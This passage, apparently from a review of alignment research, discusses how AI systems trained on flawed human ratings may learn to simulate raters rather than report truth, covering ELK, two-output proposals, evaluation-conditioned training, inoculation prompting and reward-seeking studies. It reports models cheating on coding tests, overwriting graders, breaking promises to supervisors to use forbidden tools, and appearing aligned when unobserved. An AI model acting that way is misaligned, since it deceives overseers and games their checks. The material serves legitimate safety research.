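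A direct test would train three copies of one policy on tasks where experts can establish the right answer but ordinary raters often miss mistakes. The first copy would learn from raw approval, the second from approval corrected with a fixed confusion matrix, and the third from approval corrected with error rates that the researchers remeasure on new answers in every round. New raters would then judge each copy's wrong answers. If the worked example is right, they would approve the most wrong answers from the second copy and the fewest from the third.

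The same experiment could show whether the gap between approval and correctness widens early enough to be useful, and how many gold labels are needed to detect this. It could not show what happens when AI answers become too difficult for even the experts to judge. The experts' gold labels would then contain some of the same mistakes as the raters' votes, so the measured gap would shrink while the policy got better at misleading both groups.

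## AI systems that predict their raters or are told about them

If experts make some of the same mistakes as ordinary raters, training on their gold labels rewards a network for repeating those mistakes. A network that predicts what people will say about an answer then scores better in training than one that reports whether the answer is correct. The network that predicts people's judgments has in effect learned its own rater model, which the developer did not design and cannot easily inspect. Developers could give that rater model a separate part of the network, or tell the network who is rating.

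### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge which predicted video looks best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks just as good.

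To predict the video in the second case, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The developer therefore adds a "reporter", a part of the network that reads this state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People label simple cases in which they are sure what happened, and the developer trains the reporter on those labels. At least two kinds of reporter fit them perfectly:

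- A direct translator converts the AI's own account of events into human terms. It finds where the AI represents the diamond as being and reports that.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever the video shows people what really happened. If the diamond is gone but the AI has tampered with the camera in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Similarly, a human simulator would call an answer with an invented citation correct if raters would believe the citation, even if the network represented the source as non-existent.

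Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people wrongly label a training case "safe", the simulator reproduces that label and the translator does not. If the labels are perfect, both reporters fit them equally well, and the result depends on which is easier to learn.

Better labels exclude some simulators but not all. Suppose the vault has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and a human operator deliberately uses one to fool the camera. An observer would probably think of other flaws and see nothing wrong, so the operator's labels exclude a reporter that simulates the observer. They do not exclude a reporter that checks for all 100 flaws, even though it would miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands. Gold labels have the same limit, because they penalise a model for predicting ordinary raters but not for predicting the experts.

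Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they count a method as failed if they can describe one plausible situation in which it produces a simulator. They do not estimate how often ordinary training produces one.

### One output for the rater and one for the truth

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had proposed training a model with two outputs that share one representation of the world. One output would predict how a person would answer a question, and the other would give the true answer.

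Christiano measured each part of a model by the number of bits needed to specify it, and assumed that training favours models that need fewer bits. An AI that predicts the world has to represent people anyway, including how they use language. Predicting a person's answer therefore takes perhaps only 1,000 more bits, to locate that answer in the model of the world. Giving the true answer might take 10,000 bits on top of the same model of the world, because that output needs its own rules for translating between the AI's internal terms and human language.

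The honest model in effect pays for language twice, once in its description of people and once in its output. Christiano's proposal avoids the double payment by specifying the model in two steps:

1. Specify both outputs and half of the model of the world, leaving out how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Specify the rest, considering only versions in which the two outputs agree on a set of trusted questions, which people are known to answer correctly.

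Without the agreement requirement, the second step would take N/2 bits, for a total of N + 11,000. But the requirement excludes most possible descriptions of people, since only people who use language correctly would give the true answers. Each halving of the possibilities saves one bit. If only one description in 2^10,000 meets the requirement, the total falls by 10,000 bits to N + 1,000, the same as for a model that only predicts people.

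The honest and dishonest models are now equally simple. The two outputs also agree on every trusted question, so the developer can't use those questions to tell which output gives the true answer. Christiano therefore added a second, more careful labelling process, which might combine camera footage, many people's answers and help from AI systems. The developer uses it to find questions that ordinary raters get wrong, and trains one output on the corrected labels as well as the trusted ones. The two outputs still have to agree only on the trusted questions.

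An output that predicts ordinary raters now fails on the corrected labels. One that predicts the careful process fits them, but Christiano assumed that it costs 2,000 bits because the process is more complicated than one person's answer. The table compares the combinations that fit, leaving out the N bits that all of them need:

| Trained output | Other output | Bits for both outputs | Bits saved by agreement | Net cost |
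|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Ordinary rater | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| True answer | Careful process | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Careful process | True answer | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Careful process | Careful process | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Careful process | Ordinary rater | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000 | Over 1,000 |

The combination that uses the fewest bits gives true answers. This result depends on the invented bit counts and on the last row saving few bits. For that saving to be small, the careful process and ordinary raters must agree on the trusted questions almost automatically. Christiano acknowledged that several of these assumptions could easily fail.

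Mistakes in the careful labels would also reduce the honest model's lead. If 0.5% of them are wrong, specifying which ones takes about 450 bits per 10,000 labels. The honest model needs these extra bits to fit the labels, but a model that perfectly predicts the careful process, including its mistakes, does not. A lead of 1,000 bits would disappear after about 22,000 labels, and more labels of the same quality would only put the honest model further behind.

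Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this damage. The developer can penalise an answer only when a person is confident that an alternative is better, and can train an AI critic to point out how that person might be wrong. The developer can also recheck the few labels that most influence what the model learns. Needing less data would help too. If 10,000 labels are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, but a billion labels would require a rate below one in a billion. They think these problems are easier to solve than the tie that remains when the labels are perfect.

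### Ways to get the savings without the honesty

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who worked on the proposal with Christiano, lists several problems with it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. One is that the calculation leaves out the bits needed to specify which parts of the model belong in which of the two steps. If this division takes many bits to specify, the honest model may again be the one that needs more bits overall. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution to this.

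Another problem is that a dishonest model can save bits in the same way. The proposal in effect lets a model save bits by requiring its parts to satisfy a condition, and agreement between the outputs is only one possible condition. A dishonest model could instead require that one part of each input be predictable from the rest. That condition might determine nearly everything about the world, including how people use language. Adding the agreement requirement would then save almost no more bits, so it could not offset the extra bits needed for the honest output.

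Checking agreement on all possible inputs, instead of on the training data, would prevent some of these tricks. But people cannot answer every question, so the check has to exempt questions they would not understand. This creates a loophole Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains". If the model describes people who understand nothing, every question is exempt and the check always passes. Such people would not fit the training data, but they are very simple to describe, so the requirement is easy to satisfy and saves few bits. Hubinger considers this close to fatal for the revised version.

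A model could also describe people who never end up in situations where their answers would be hard to match. For example, it could leave out what people would say after living for a million years by assuming that they never choose to live that long. The training data would not contradict this assumption.

Christiano and colleagues later gave a more general reason to look beyond the proposal, which assumes that predicting people takes few bits because the reporter can reuse the AI's existing description of them. A reporter could instead learn its own simple model of how people judge videos, which might still take fewer bits than translating the AI's internal state. In that case, preventing reuse would not remove the simulator's advantage.

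In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. One group of proposals aimed to detect simulators by their contents. A simulator has to represent what people believe, so it should be easy to adapt into a predictor of other human behaviour, and the developer could penalise reporters that can be adapted this way. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) gives the counterexample of a simulator whose calculations are deliberately scrambled so that they are useless for anything except answering the reporter's questions. The scrambled simulator would pass the test, and if simulating people is much simpler than translating the AI's internal state, it may still be simpler than an honest reporter.

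This counterexample does not apply directly to the two-output proposal, which gives the prediction of raters its own output instead of penalising it. But the counterexample means that failing to find a rater model inside a network is weak evidence that the network has none.

### Describing the rater in the prompt

Another group of contestants suggested training on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, tagging each judgment with the evaluator's rank. The developer would then ask for answers at a higher rank than any in the data. The tags prevent the model from learning to imitate just one evaluator, because it has to reproduce the mistakes of each one. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might learn which people in the data each tag refers to, and could then behave badly when given a tag that none of them could have had.

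*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea that uses descriptions instead of ranks. Each training prompt describes the judge of the answer. After training, the developer describes a better judge in the prompt than any used in training.

In their first experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 6,300 slanted answers to political prompts. Each prompt labelled the evaluator's perspective as strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. They then gave the model 1,350 new pairs of prompts from opposing political sides with the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. An AI judge found that the model treated both sides equally in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% after training on the same answers without labels and 49.4% with randomly assigned labels.

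The untrained model scored 82.0% with the same "unbiased" instruction, although it refused more often. The labels therefore prevented about half of the damage from the slanted answers but did not make the model fairer than it was before training. Part of the benefit may come from ordinary instruction-following. The untrained model could already follow an instruction to be unbiased, and training with random labels may have taught the comparison model to ignore labels. "Unbiased" also lies between the progressive and conservative labels, so the model did not have to go beyond the range of evaluators it was trained on.

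The second experiment did require that. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and half of the answers were wrong. The reward depended on the simulated rater's suggestibility, s:

| User's answer | Model says it is right | Model says it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which the prompt showed as a suggestibility level between 33% and 100%. Approving a wrong answer earns more than rejecting it when s is above 1 and less when s is below 1. Both average one point over the whole range, so without access to s, a model earns as much by agreeing with everything as by checking the sums. When the prompt includes the level, the model can earn more by rejecting wrong answers whenever the level is below 67% (s = 1).

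After training, Harris and colleagues set the level to 0%. The model then wrongly agreed with the user on 21.6% of problems, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% after training with random labels. Judging by the accuracy figures, these are shares of all problems, including those where the user was right. Only half of the users' answers were wrong, so the model approved roughly 43% of wrong answers, compared with roughly 96% after training without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. The model learned to use the label in six of them and remained as sycophantic as the original model in the other three.

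The successful runs show that a model can extend a pattern to a stricter rater than any in its training. But training had already rewarded the model for rejecting wrong answers at every level below 67%, so it only had to continue that pattern. The Alignment Research Center's objection concerns a harder case, in which the imagined rater notices mistakes that all the real raters missed. If even the strictest rater in the data approves invented citations, no training example shows that a stricter rater would reject them.

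The method also taught the model to agree wrongly more often when the label described a more suggestible rater, so anyone who can change the prompt could bring the sycophancy back. Harris and colleagues recognise that people could misuse the method. They also think a model might discount a description of an ideal evaluator if it had learned that no such evaluator exists, though they expect it to take the description at least partly at face value.

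### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting also adds context to the training prompt, but that context asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training data containing programs written only to pass the supplied tests. The developer changes the prompts to request such programs. The model can then fit the data by following the request, so training puts less pressure on it to write such programs when nobody asks. The researchers found that a prompt protects better if it strongly elicits the behaviour before training.

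MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) applied inoculation prompting to reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. Adding one line to the system prompt during training to present cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, though the models still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks. The researchers argue that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission weakens the association. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* (2026), Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting when it trains Claude.

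Later studies found that the unwanted behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the one used in training. In *Conditional Misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models also misbehaved under some harmless system prompts, which is stronger evidence than misbehaviour under the original prompt, because that prompt itself asks for malice.

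*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that marks the unwanted behaviour with an invented word. All three new prompts that contained the word increased misbehaviour. Prompts that negated the inoculation instruction or replaced the word with English synonyms often did too, although the effect varied widely in strength between training runs. The models had apparently learned to respond more to the word than to the meaning of the sentence.

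*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a way to stop the inoculation prompt from triggering the unwanted behaviour. After inoculation, the developer records the model's answers without the prompt and trains the model to give the same answers when the prompt is present. The developer would still have to consider paraphrases of the prompt, which can also bring the behaviour back.

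### Training on documents about cheating and graders

Information about rewards can also make a model more likely to pursue them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained language models at Anthropic on two sets of invented documents. One set described Claude as often cheating to get rewards, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of cheating.

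In the largest model from Hu and colleagues' main series, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of cheating from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. But both sets increased the share of responses with reasoning about rewards, from 0.5% to 7.3% after the documents about a cheating Claude and to 2.2% after those about an honest Claude. They think the second increase occurred because some of the documents about an honest Claude included the argument that doing what users want is the best way to maximise reward.

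Realistic further training removed the most serious effects, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program, and left only weaker ones. The documents may still have had a hidden effect. In another experiment, the researchers used further training to suppress the models' interest in rewards, then trained them in a simple environment that encouraged cheating. Models that had seen the documents about a cheating Claude became considerably more reward-seeking than the others.

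In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used similar documents to measure reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is an automated process that scores the model's answers. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate an example.

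They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
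| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at nearly the same rate before it saw any documents, so the first set of documents did not teach it to lie. The early and late versions differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received. Across 14 programming evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preferred coding style also grew during training, while its handling of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less.

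Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on tasks where the models could cheat. On one style choice in short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Still, the model that Qi and colleagues trained on exploitable tasks behaved similarly, taking harmful actions to satisfy graders but appearing aligned when no grader was apparent.

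### When information about raters helps and when it harms

These studies used different models, tasks and measures, so comparing them can suggest explanations but not establish them.

| Study | What the model is told | Where | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues | How biased or suggestible the evaluator is | In each training prompt | Less bias and sycophancy when the prompt describes a better evaluator |
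| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Cheating is acceptable | In the system prompt during training | Cheating continues, but causes less misbehaviour elsewhere |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude cheats, or never cheats | In documents | More or less cheating, and more reasoning about rewards in both cases |
| Højmark and colleagues | What the grader and the developer prefer | In documents | A model with more reinforcement learning follows the grader more |

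How widely the information applies explains the difference better than whether it is in prompts or documents. The latter is not enough by itself, since documents about an honest Claude reduced cheating and inoculation prompts left triggers behind. In the successful cases, the information links a flawed reward to a particular circumstance, such as a suggestible rater or permission to cheat, which the developer can remove after training. A document about what graders reward describes the world in general, so it still applies when the model is in use.

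The effect also depends on what the model has already learned to pursue. Højmark and colleagues gave the same documents to both versions of o3, and the version with more reinforcement learning responded much more strongly. Telling such a model about its raters' weaknesses is riskier than telling a model that mostly follows its instructions.

Evaluation-Conditioned Training deliberately makes a model's behaviour depend on a description of its evaluator, which is uncomfortably close to what Højmark and colleagues measure as reward-seeking. The model in the arithmetic experiment agreed less when the prompt described a strict rater and more when it described a suggestible one. Its honesty after training therefore depends on the prompt still describing a strict rater and on the model acting as if that description were true. A more capable model might notice from the conversation that the real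 user is easily persuaded. Inoculation prompting does not require a description of an ideal rater after training, but later prompts must not resemble the ones used in training.

A developer could check for this dependence by describing strict and suggestible raters to the finished model and comparing its answers. But a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model's output stated that it should side with users because graders would reward that. This is one reason they changed the model's beliefs through documents. A developer could do the same with a copy of a model trained on descriptions of its raters, to find out whether it had learned to be accurate or only to give each rater what that rater rewards.
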